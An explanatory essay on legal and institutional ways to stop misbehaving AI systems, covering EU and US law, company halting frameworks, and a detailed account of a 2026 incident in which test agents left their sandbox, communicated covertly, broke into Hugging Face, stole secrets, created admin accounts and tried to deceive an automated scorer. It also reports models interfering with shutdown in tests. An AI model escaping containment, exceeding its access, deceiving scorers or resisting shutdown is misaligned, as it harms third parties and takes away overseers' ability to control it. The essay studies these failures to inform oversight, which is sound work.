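# Legal and institutional means of shutting down misbehaving AI systems

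## Why would an AI system need a legal means of shutdown as well as a technical one?

Companies that train or run AI systems can stop them by closing an account, cutting a connection or taking a model off their servers. Legal and institutional means of shutdown supplement these technical controls with requirements that companies keep their systems stoppable and report serious failures, and with government agency orders and court rulings. They matter when a company does not know its system is doing harm, knows but prefers not to act, or controls only part of what has to stop.

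The company that trains a model is its developer. The company that runs an AI system or builds a service on one is the operator, and it often uses someone else's model.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes a switch, which is a device, from stopping, which is a legal and institutional practice. Stopping requires somebody with the authority to use the switch, evidence good enough to justify using it, and some accountability for acting too late or by mistake. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models from rival laboratories independently code some 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents. He found no stop at all in roughly 80% of the 1,213 entries he kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene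 but nobody had clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and systems that act autonomously, the technical ability to stop was itself mostly missing.

The exact percentage deserves little weight because language models made those judgements, and some of the judgements concern what somebody could have done but didn't. The split between legal and technical problems is more useful, since a better off-switch would have done little about most of the fraud, and the robots needed a physical means of stopping that a clearer statute would not have provided.

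### What runs when a company deploys a model

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto servers with specialised chips and runs it, which engineers call inference. A popular model runs as many identical copies at once across several data centres, and each copy handles requests from many unrelated users.

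Most of those users reach the servers through an app or an operator's product that passes their requests to the model. The servers may belong to the developer or to a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Google, that offers the model to its own customers. Each place or service in which the model runs is a deployment, and one model can have thousands. Some deployments are agents, which take actions as well as write answers. An agent needs credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let software use an email account, a database or a company's bank card.

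Take an invented travel agency. It builds a booking assistant on a developer's model, rents the model through a cloud platform, and gives the assistant credentials for an airline's reservation system and for a payment account. One night the assistant starts buying tickets that nobody wanted. Quite a few parties can do something about this:

- The travel agency can switch off the assistant.
- The airline or the payment company can close the account the assistant uses.
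- The cloud platform can suspend the travel agency as a customer.
- The developer can withdraw the model.

Only the developer's step affects other deployments, although the platform's may too if it withdraws the model from all its customers. This hardly matters if the fault is in the travel agency's own software, but if it is in the model, every other business that built on the model may have the same problem. The travel agency lacks the information to warn those businesses and has no power over their systems.

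Perez distinguishes between a model and the program around it. When a model is told to send an email, it only produces a request. The program, which holds the email account, sends the email. Because that program is conventional software, revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will halt it whatever the model produces. Whether anyone can stop the system therefore depends on what the program is allowed to do and who controls its permissions.

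*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes revoking an agent's access as harder than removing a departing employee's, because the reasons to revoke it include a changed prompt, a new model version, a leaked credential and an abnormal pattern of calls. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without anyone releasing new code. Agents can also delegate to sub-agents, which may keep running after the parent is stopped. Partly for this reason, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "legal kill switch", under which revoking one authorisation would invalidate every credential derived from it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "there's no single plug to pull" for the most capable systems, which run across many computers.

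All of this depends on somebody controlling access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off access, because anyone can download the weights and run them.

### The technical line of defence and the legal one

The technical defences are monitoring, isolation, revoking access and a stop control. Monitoring means watching what a system does to catch mistakes or unauthorised actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). The monitor is now often another AI model, which reviews the system's actions and written reasoning. Isolation keeps a system in a closed environment with no route to the internet or other machines. Revoking access takes away its credentials, and a stop control ends the running process.

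The legal means of shutdown consist of duties on companies, reports to authorities, government orders and courts. They depend on technical controls to take effect. If a judge orders a model off the market, an engineer at the developer, the cloud platform or the operator has to carry out the order, using whatever controls that company has already built. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

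So a legal means of shutdown depends on a technical one, and law cannot make up for a missing control when it is needed. Perez argues that law can settle in advance where interruption must be possible and who must provide it. Even then, there is a gap between the order and the halt, during which the system runs without authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that companies record the order and the halt as separate events, each with its own timestamp, and measure the time between them.

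A legal means of shutdown is needed partly because the companies that hold the technical controls have reasons not to use them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, note that withdrawing a model can damage a company's reputation, lose it money and create legal problems. A company that withdraws a model as a precaution may also lose ground to a rival that does not. They expect companies to become more reluctant as their models are more widely used. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had built anything on either by then. It would be harder to withdraw a model that runs inside thousands of other companies' products.

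Technical controls can also fail. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from AISI's testing of frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, that many of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, also expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

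There is disagreement about how worrying the shutdown findings are. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that the most comprehensive study used a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that the problem it identified lay largely with one of thirteen models. Perez grants that the experiments show such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. He still concludes that shutdown has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter or get around, because instructions and training do not reliably secure it. That seems right even on Thorstad's reading of the evidence, since outside controls are also useful against ordinary bugs. But these controls belong to someone, often to several parties, and getting all of them to act is a legal problem.

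### Graduated measures

A shutdown can be partial. O'Brien and colleagues describe a range of steps a developer can take while it controls access to the model. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to real incidents, includes several of the same steps. In the table, the examples about facial recognition and Tay are real and the rest are invented.

| Measure | Plain example |
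|---|---|
| Throttling: slow the system down | A developer caps the number of requests per hour after customers start running agents around the clock |
| Blocking some users | A developer closes the accounts of a group that uses the model to write fraudulent emails |
| Keeping only approved users | Emergency services keep their access while everyone else loses it |
| Disabling a capability or tool | The travel agency's assistant can still search for flights but can no longer pay for them |
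| Barring a use or a class of customer | Several technology companies announced in 2020 that they would stop selling facial recognition to police |
| Returning to an older version | An operator goes back to last month's checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after an update misfires |
| Full shutdown | Microsoft takes Tay offline |

Developers can combine these, and the right choice depends on the danger. Filtering outputs suits a model that might reveal a dangerous biological design, because a single answer could do harm. A cap on volume suits mass-produced misinformation, where the harm comes from quantity.

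Restricting access to a model instead of removing it sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which outsiders keep breaking a model's safeguards. The company considers limiting access to trusted customers, but realises that the attackers could hack those customers' accounts to continue the attack, so it removes the model for everyone.

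Cloud platforms and operators have their own versions of these steps. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes steps for cloud platforms that include limiting the rate of requests, suspending one customer, retiring one model version after notice and, in a catastrophe, terminating the whole platform. It finds that four vendors offer these measures only in part. For operators, Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials involved.

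*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends a graduated response to loss of control, where a system pursues aims that neither its developer nor its operator intended and nobody can readily stop it. Responders should match their measures to the severity of the incident and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. This approach is sensible, but escalating in steps takes time, and according to the same paper, the worst systems can be expected to prepare for containment measures in advance. Starting with mild measures limits the disruption from a false alarm, but it is dangerous if the suspicion is true. Somebody has to decide how much evidence justifies skipping the milder measures, a question that better engineering will not settle.

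### The six steps of every stop

Whoever orders a stop, and however drastic it is, the same six things have to happen.

1. Detect. Somebody notices that something is wrong. Good monitoring can do this before any harm occurs: Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps ahead. Others are less hopeful about the hardest cases. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.
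2. Attribute. Somebody works out which system is responsible, down to the model, the version and the deployment. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.
3. Decide. A person or body with the authority to act chooses a measure, on evidence that others may contest.
4. Transmit the order. The decision has to reach whoever controls the relevant part, and the recipient has to know that it is genuine. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger, who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.
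5. Carry it out. Somebody uses the technical control. This can be very quick. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites NVIDIA's statement that its monitoring hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary.
6. Verify. Somebody confirms that the system has stopped everywhere it was meant to stop, sub-agents included. If one copy is still running, much of the work begins again.

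When the six steps happen in sequence, the total delay is the sum of their durations. In an invented example, if detection takes 14 days, attribution four days, the decision one day, transmission two hours, the technical halt one hour and verification one day, the total is 483 hours. Making the technical halt instantaneous would save one hour, or about 0.2% of the total. Halving the detection time would save a week, or about 35%. A fast switch is worth having, particularly for a system that can do great damage in minutes, but it reduces the total delay very little when detection takes two weeks.

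The steps can overlap. A cautious operator may pause everything that looks suspicious and determine attribution afterwards. A developer can also decide partly in advance by setting thresholds at which a restriction applies automatically. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where failures develop quickly, and human triggers where the choice needs deliberation or the thresholds might miss something.

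Law can shorten some of these steps and lengthen others. A duty to report failures can bring them to an authority's attention sooner, and if the legislature has already assigned the power to act, there is no need to argue about who may decide. But decisions take longer when an agency must assemble evidence before it acts or a court must hear both sides. Perez finds that existing institutions can stop systems once the harm is visible, especially when it is public. They do much worse with small harms that must be stopped before they add up, and with catastrophic harms that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build its record.

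## What must developers and operators be able to stop?

A shutdown order can only use controls that already exist, so the duties that matter first are those that specify what controls companies must build and when they must use them without waiting for an order. The European Union has the most detailed set. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires companies to design a means of interruption into certain systems, withdraw faulty ones and suspend their use. As of December 2026, none of those duties applies yet. The rules on stopping a model that already apply mostly cover developers of the largest models, and they largely hold each company to conditions it wrote itself.

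### The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems

The duties to interrupt, withdraw and suspend apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are standalone systems used in sensitive fields. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The travel agency's runaway booking assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because selling plane tickets is not on the list.

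The Act calls developers "providers" and operators "deployers". The provider of a high-risk system is whichever company sells it under its own name, even if another company trained the model inside it. If a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on a laboratory's model and sells it to an employer, the firm has the developer's duties for the tool, the employer has the operator's, and the laboratory has separate duties for its model.

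| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | What they must do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The system's developer | None: it is a design requirement | Make the system one that a person can oversee and interrupt | Before the system goes on sale |
| Article 20(1) | The system's developer | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and operators | "Immediately" |
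| Article 20(2) | The system's developer | Knowledge that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Investigate the causes and inform the authorities | "Immediately" |
| Article 26(5) | The operator | Reason to think that normal use may create such a danger | Suspend use, and tell the developer or distributor and the authority | "Without undue delay" for the notice; no separate deadline for the suspension |

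Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The state matters because some systems do more damage if they stop abruptly halfway through a task. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the developer may either build the measure into the system or specify one for the operator to put in place. A written procedure could satisfy it. The same article also calls for developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output. This is sensible because overseers who never doubt a system have no reason to stop it.

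Article 20 applies once the system is on the market, mainly when the system breaches the Act. If the software firm learns that its tool is dangerous, the second paragraph requires it to investigate and inform the authorities, but does not repeat the instruction to withdraw. This gap may be narrow, because a dangerous system will usually breach some requirement on accuracy or risk management, but a firm could still use it to argue for delay. The firm could also choose among remedies. Withdrawal stops further supply and recall takes back or disables what users already have, but a software fix may be enough if it makes the tool comply with the Act.

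The operator's threshold is lower. Under Article 26, the employer needs only reason to consider that using the tool according to its instructions may present a risk. It does not have to prove fault or identify the cause. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them, which should help with attribution later. But as with the travel agency's assistant, suspending the tool stops only the employer's own use, and other customers can keep using it until the software firm acts.

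The law doesn't define "immediately" or "without undue delay" in hours. That is normal in product law, where the typical fault is something like an overheating toaster. But an AI agent can empty an account in minutes, so a company could act fairly promptly by legal standards and still be far too late to prevent the loss.

### What applies now and what doesn't

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems inside regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise compliance were late.

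The Act also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A single unit sold before the deadline exempts all later units of the same type and model. If the software firm sells its CV-screening tool to one employer in November 2027, it can go on selling the unchanged tool to thousands of others without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. How much the exemption matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. AI products change often, so many may lose the exemption within a year or two, but it gives firms a reason to launch early and update as little as possible.

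The Act's prohibitions are already in force. Since 2 December 2026 they have covered systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. If a general image tool could foreseeably be used to produce such material, its developer must have safeguards that reliably prevent this and must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. For ordinary AI products, this is the closest the Act currently comes to requiring developers to intervene after release.

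The duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have also applied since 2 August 2025. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency AICEP, the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

### Rules for the most capable models

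The strictest of these duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, is the closest thing in current EU practice to a condition for stopping a model. A company that signs it agrees to develop, release or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon will not be, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

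The Code's condition also covers development, which Articles 14, 20 and 26 do not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI before release. A company could therefore have to stop training a model it has not released.

But the company decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of this framework. At least every 12 months, it must assess whether the framework is adequate and record any failures to follow it. So the AI Office should be able to catch a company that ignores its own limits. It is less clear what the office would do about a company that set its limits too high, although the Code states, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, that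 following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Companies may also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show compliance some other way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, decides whether to deploy a model and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The statute does not require a company to be able to shut a model down, or say when it must do so. It makes the company's own conditions enforceable, but the company can change them.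 If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is now much like SB 53. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a legal limit that no company could rewrite. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that it would be amended to bring it close to SB 53, and the amendments removed the prohibition.

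*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, illustrates such a framework for a hypothetical developer aiming to satisfy both the Code and SB 53. The developer runs lighter tests at set points, including each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), and proceeds only while it judges the risk acceptable. METR says it does not believe the example "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could presumably copy most of it, comply with much of the law and still have a model that it ought to switch off.

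### The shutdown clause California rejected

SB 1047, a California bill that passed the legislature in August 2024 but did not become law, would have directly required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Before training a model that would cost more than $100 million to train, a developer would have had to build in the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Full shutdown meant stopping the training of the model and the operation of every copy and derivative under the developer's control. Developers would have had to write down in advance when they would order a shutdown, and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

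In the best-known objection to the clause, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on an open-weight model that somebody else might be able to delete. The final text partly addressed this by covering only copies the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to downloaded copies, which are the hardest to stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 on broader grounds. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

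Newsom's objection is a fair criticism of the threshold. It is less persuasive against the shutdown clause, because a duty's failure to cover some dangerous models is a weak reason to exempt the largest ones. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act revives the idea of a shutdown duty.

### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, voluntarily agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The agreement had no enforcement mechanism, and each company chose its own thresholds.

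Several companies then wrote conditions for halting into their frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached its "Critical" level of capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 likewise required development to stop at its highest level of risk. These conditions concern models more dangerous than the companies believed they had. They also deal mainly with whether to proceed with a new model, and give much less detail about how to remove one that millions of people already use.

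The promises can also weaken as competition grows. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That argument may well be right. If so, a voluntary promise to halt is least reliable when several companies are close to the same dangerous capability, which is when it would be most needed.

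### What a company would have to prepare

A halting condition is useful only if the company can act on it. In 2023, before the Seoul commitments and the state laws, O'Brien and colleagues gave the fullest early account of what that requires. They borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity and called the steps a developer can take after release "deployment corrections". Much of the later discussion uses their ideas. A 2024 report from their institute, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, made deployment corrections one layer in a wider defence and stressed that they depend on preset thresholds and continuous logging.

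Most of the work comes before anything goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues ask developers to prepare:

- Thresholds tied to particular threats. In their example, evidence that somebody has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen triggers an emergency meeting, after which most users go back to an older model.
- A written response plan that names the team, assigns each decision to somebody and covers the absence of senior staff.
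- Training in likely or especially serious incidents, including ones that nobody has foreseen.
- Fallbacks for customers whose own services are critical to safety, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff.
- Contracts that let the developer restrict the model. Otherwise a promise of minimum uptime could push it to restore a dangerous model too early.
- Agreements with any partner that holds the model weights, so that it follows the developer's decision.

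One of their invented cases shows why a company must settle in advance who can decide to shut a model down. A user asks a model to develop an antiviral drug. To get more computing power, it hijacks other users' requests in the middle of the night. Once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential customers. By 5am the security team has concluded there has been a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

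The case also shows how a reasonable-looking trigger can fire late. At first about 15% of answers are wrong, but people see only one in ten of those because software consumes the rest. If the limit counts complaints as a share of all answers, and every person who sees a wrong answer complains, complaints come to 1.5%. They reach the 3% limit only when 30% of answers are wrong, which takes another hour. Halving the limit would have caught the fault sooner but caused more false alarms. The proposal therefore sets low thresholds for mild measures such as filtering and high ones for shutdown.

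O'Brien and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to stop a model. They cite the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the line, and Amazon's practice of letting customer service staff pull a defective product. Giving more people this authority reduces the chance of missing an emergency but makes unnecessary stops more likely. For a model that hospitals or banks rely on, it probably makes sense to let many people trigger a small restriction but only a few trigger a full shutdown, as long as one of those few is always available.

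Little of this has become law. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it responds to critical safety incidents, and the Code requires it to clearly define who is responsible for managing the response. Neither requires the company to arrange fallbacks for customers or show how long a withdrawal would take.

### Does a required stop control work?

Complying with a duty to have a stop control shows, at most, that a company has one. High-risk systems will have to be checked against Article 14 before they go on sale, but the developers of most stand-alone systems will do this check themselves. The check also covers only the system as designed, so it cannot establish whether the employer's overseer will notice a problem when busy, or whether the stop button will still work after a year of updates.

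Drills would be better evidence, but a few successful ones would not show that a stop is reliable. If a stop fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Even with a failure rate of 26%, ten drills in a row would all succeed about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, a company would need 299 successes in a row. No company will withdraw a popular model that many times for practice, so drills on a small share of traffic are more realistic. Even a few of these would expose faults such as an expired password or a missing phone number, which are probably the most common reasons for a stop to fail.

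Public evidence of shutdown drills is hard to find. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two tabletop exercises with AI companies, in which participants talked through a security incident involving AI. The exercises mainly covered sharing information and coordinating a response, and nobody had to switch off a live model within a time limit. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and the Code calls for external assurance only "as appropriate". By contrast, brokers in US securities markets must review their controls on automated trading every year, and their chief executives must certify those controls.

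O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI has blocked its service in Italy, barred particular internet addresses and withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 was a harder test, which the company met only by cutting off all users. In all these cases the company was willing to act and the software did not resist. They are decent evidence that a developer can take its own product offline, but almost none that it could stop a model that resists.

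## How quickly can a developer stop its own models?

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows, with unusually exact times, how long one company took to stop its own models. During internal tests, models left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert that set off its response, and it took ten days to shut down the last checkpoint it knew of. Hugging Face had already locked out the last of the agents six days before the alert, so neither step helped it.

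OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives dates for each stage and exact times for some. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, but the report is still largely OpenAI's own account of its conduct.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders find the message board after a security alert; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
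| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload a shared server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert reaches OpenAI's security team, which begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and blocks the evaluation |
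| 23 July | OpenAI counts all workloads using the model family as shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and inference on the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint |

### Three warnings before the intrusion

People at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before any agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, but each time a later step failed.

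In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared server, although each agent was supposed to be working alone. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant this was.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They also found the message board. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI does not give their reasons, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company's report for containing essentially no reasoning by its employees. The responders may have expected to see hacking in a hacking test, in which case a more sensitive detector would not have changed the outcome.

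On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the shared server. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. The responders had closed the routes they knew about, but OpenAI was still running a model that had learned during training to look for such routes.

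WIRED quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as saying of early July, "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". OpenAI at first understood the Hugging Face intrusion primarily as a security issue, and only later as a problem with how its models pursued hard tasks, according to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. A developer that sees such an incident as a security problem will patch the server, which is necessary but leaves the model running.

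### What ended the intrusion

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The reviewers think an outside process probably killed them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

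The intrusion ended partly because of an event the reviewers could not explain and partly because of the victim's own defences. The review covered events only up to 13 July, and its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes, so it does not show how well or how quickly OpenAI carried out the later shutdown.

OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. It made the connection on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The companies needed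 to compare evidence to make the connection, and doing so earlier might have saved a day or two.

### From the alert to the last checkpoint

The delays are longer at some steps of the stop than at others. Identifying the test behind the alert, deciding to stop it and passing on the order share a row in the table because OpenAI does not publish separate times for them.

| Step | Start | End | Delay |
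|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the intrusion | First theft of secrets from a Hugging Face server, 11 July, 04:38 UTC | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 UTC | 8 days 7 hours |
| Identify the test, decide and transmit the order | The alert | First tests stopped, 19 July, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Link the tests to Hugging Face | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 4 days |
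| Carry out the stop: the tests | First tests stopped, 19 July | Evaluation blocked, 20 July | About a day |
| Carry out the stop: the models | Evaluation blocked, 20 July | Main model and derivatives stopped, 25 July | 5 days |
| Verify | Main model and derivatives stopped, 25 July | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 4 days |

Counting from late May instead gives 54 days before the alert, but that measures how long OpenAI failed to act on what some of its staff had seen, which is a different problem from failing to detect an intrusion.

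Stopping the agents at the moment of the alert would not have helped Hugging Face, but it would have spared OpenAI considerable harm. At 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 16:00 the agents had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account, 49 minutes before the first stops.

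By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had blocked the evaluation and cut the research environment's outbound connections, and its technical report lists no later attack by these agents. OpenAI spent the rest of the ten days after the alert finding and disabling the models themselves.

That work was harder to finish than it first appeared. OpenAI counted every workload in the model family as shut down by 23 July, but dates the end of training and inference on the main model to 25 July and does not explain the difference. On 28 July, in an update to *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model. The next day it shut down another checkpoint from the same family.

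### Why one company needed days

The delay in stopping these models came from inside OpenAI. The company owned them and had every reason to stop them, and no customer or dispute over jurisdiction slowed it down.

OpenAI's inventory of models was evidently incomplete. A training run can leave many checkpoints in different places, and researchers may train further models from any of them. Responders cannot shut down a checkpoint that they do not know is running. OpenAI describes the one it found on 29 July as "low-traffic", which suggests that responders can easily miss little-used copies when they look for activity. The company is now developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the whole organisation by workload, agent or task, and its responders apparently had nothing equivalent in July.

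Shared infrastructure made the stop slower and less complete. Many training and testing workloads used the same server and, until early July, the same credential for it, so cutting off the server also interrupted legitimate research. The shared server also let agents benefit from runs that had already ended. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Because ending a run does not remove what it has left behind, responders had to disable 311 message repositories, delete 22 administrator accounts and rebuild the affected cluster.

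Responders also had to preserve evidence. Files that OpenAI saved from the outside account showed the link to Hugging Face, so deleting everything at once could have left the intrusion unexplained for longer. WIRED reports that attorneys general from 15 US states later asked the company to preserve evidence. OpenAI does not say how much time preservation added. It moved the checkpoints into restricted storage instead of destroying them. This keeps them available for study, but somebody with access could run them again.

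Even well-preserved evidence was difficult to use. Wijk and colleagues found actions that agents had disguised in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although these were small tests. Resets had erased parts of many other transcripts. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes that took some time to catch. If a company must understand everything its agents have done before it can declare a stop complete, verification may take far longer than switching them off.

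### Research runs and public products

These were internal research runs, and only a small number of OpenAI staff used the main model. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, in a test configuration with reduced safeguards. OpenAI stopped the tests without interrupting the public service, so the case does not show how quickly it could withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from its customers.

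Stopping a public product could take less than ten days. A developer may be able to cut off its public service at a few central points, while its researchers keep experimental copies in places that nobody has listed. Customers and partners who rely on the service are a separate obstacle to stopping it.

The agents also did little to avoid a shutdown. They tried to deceive the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. A model that hid copies of itself from responders could take much longer to stop.

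Other developers have had similar containment failures. Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is unclear whether the law covers such internal runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that EU reporting rules may not apply to the main model, and the scope of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act is also in question.

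### What OpenAI has changed

The most important change reverses the burden of proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that for the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. If the new rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, responders should have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule still relies on judgement, since a responder might dismiss an alert as false because the test is meant to involve hacking.

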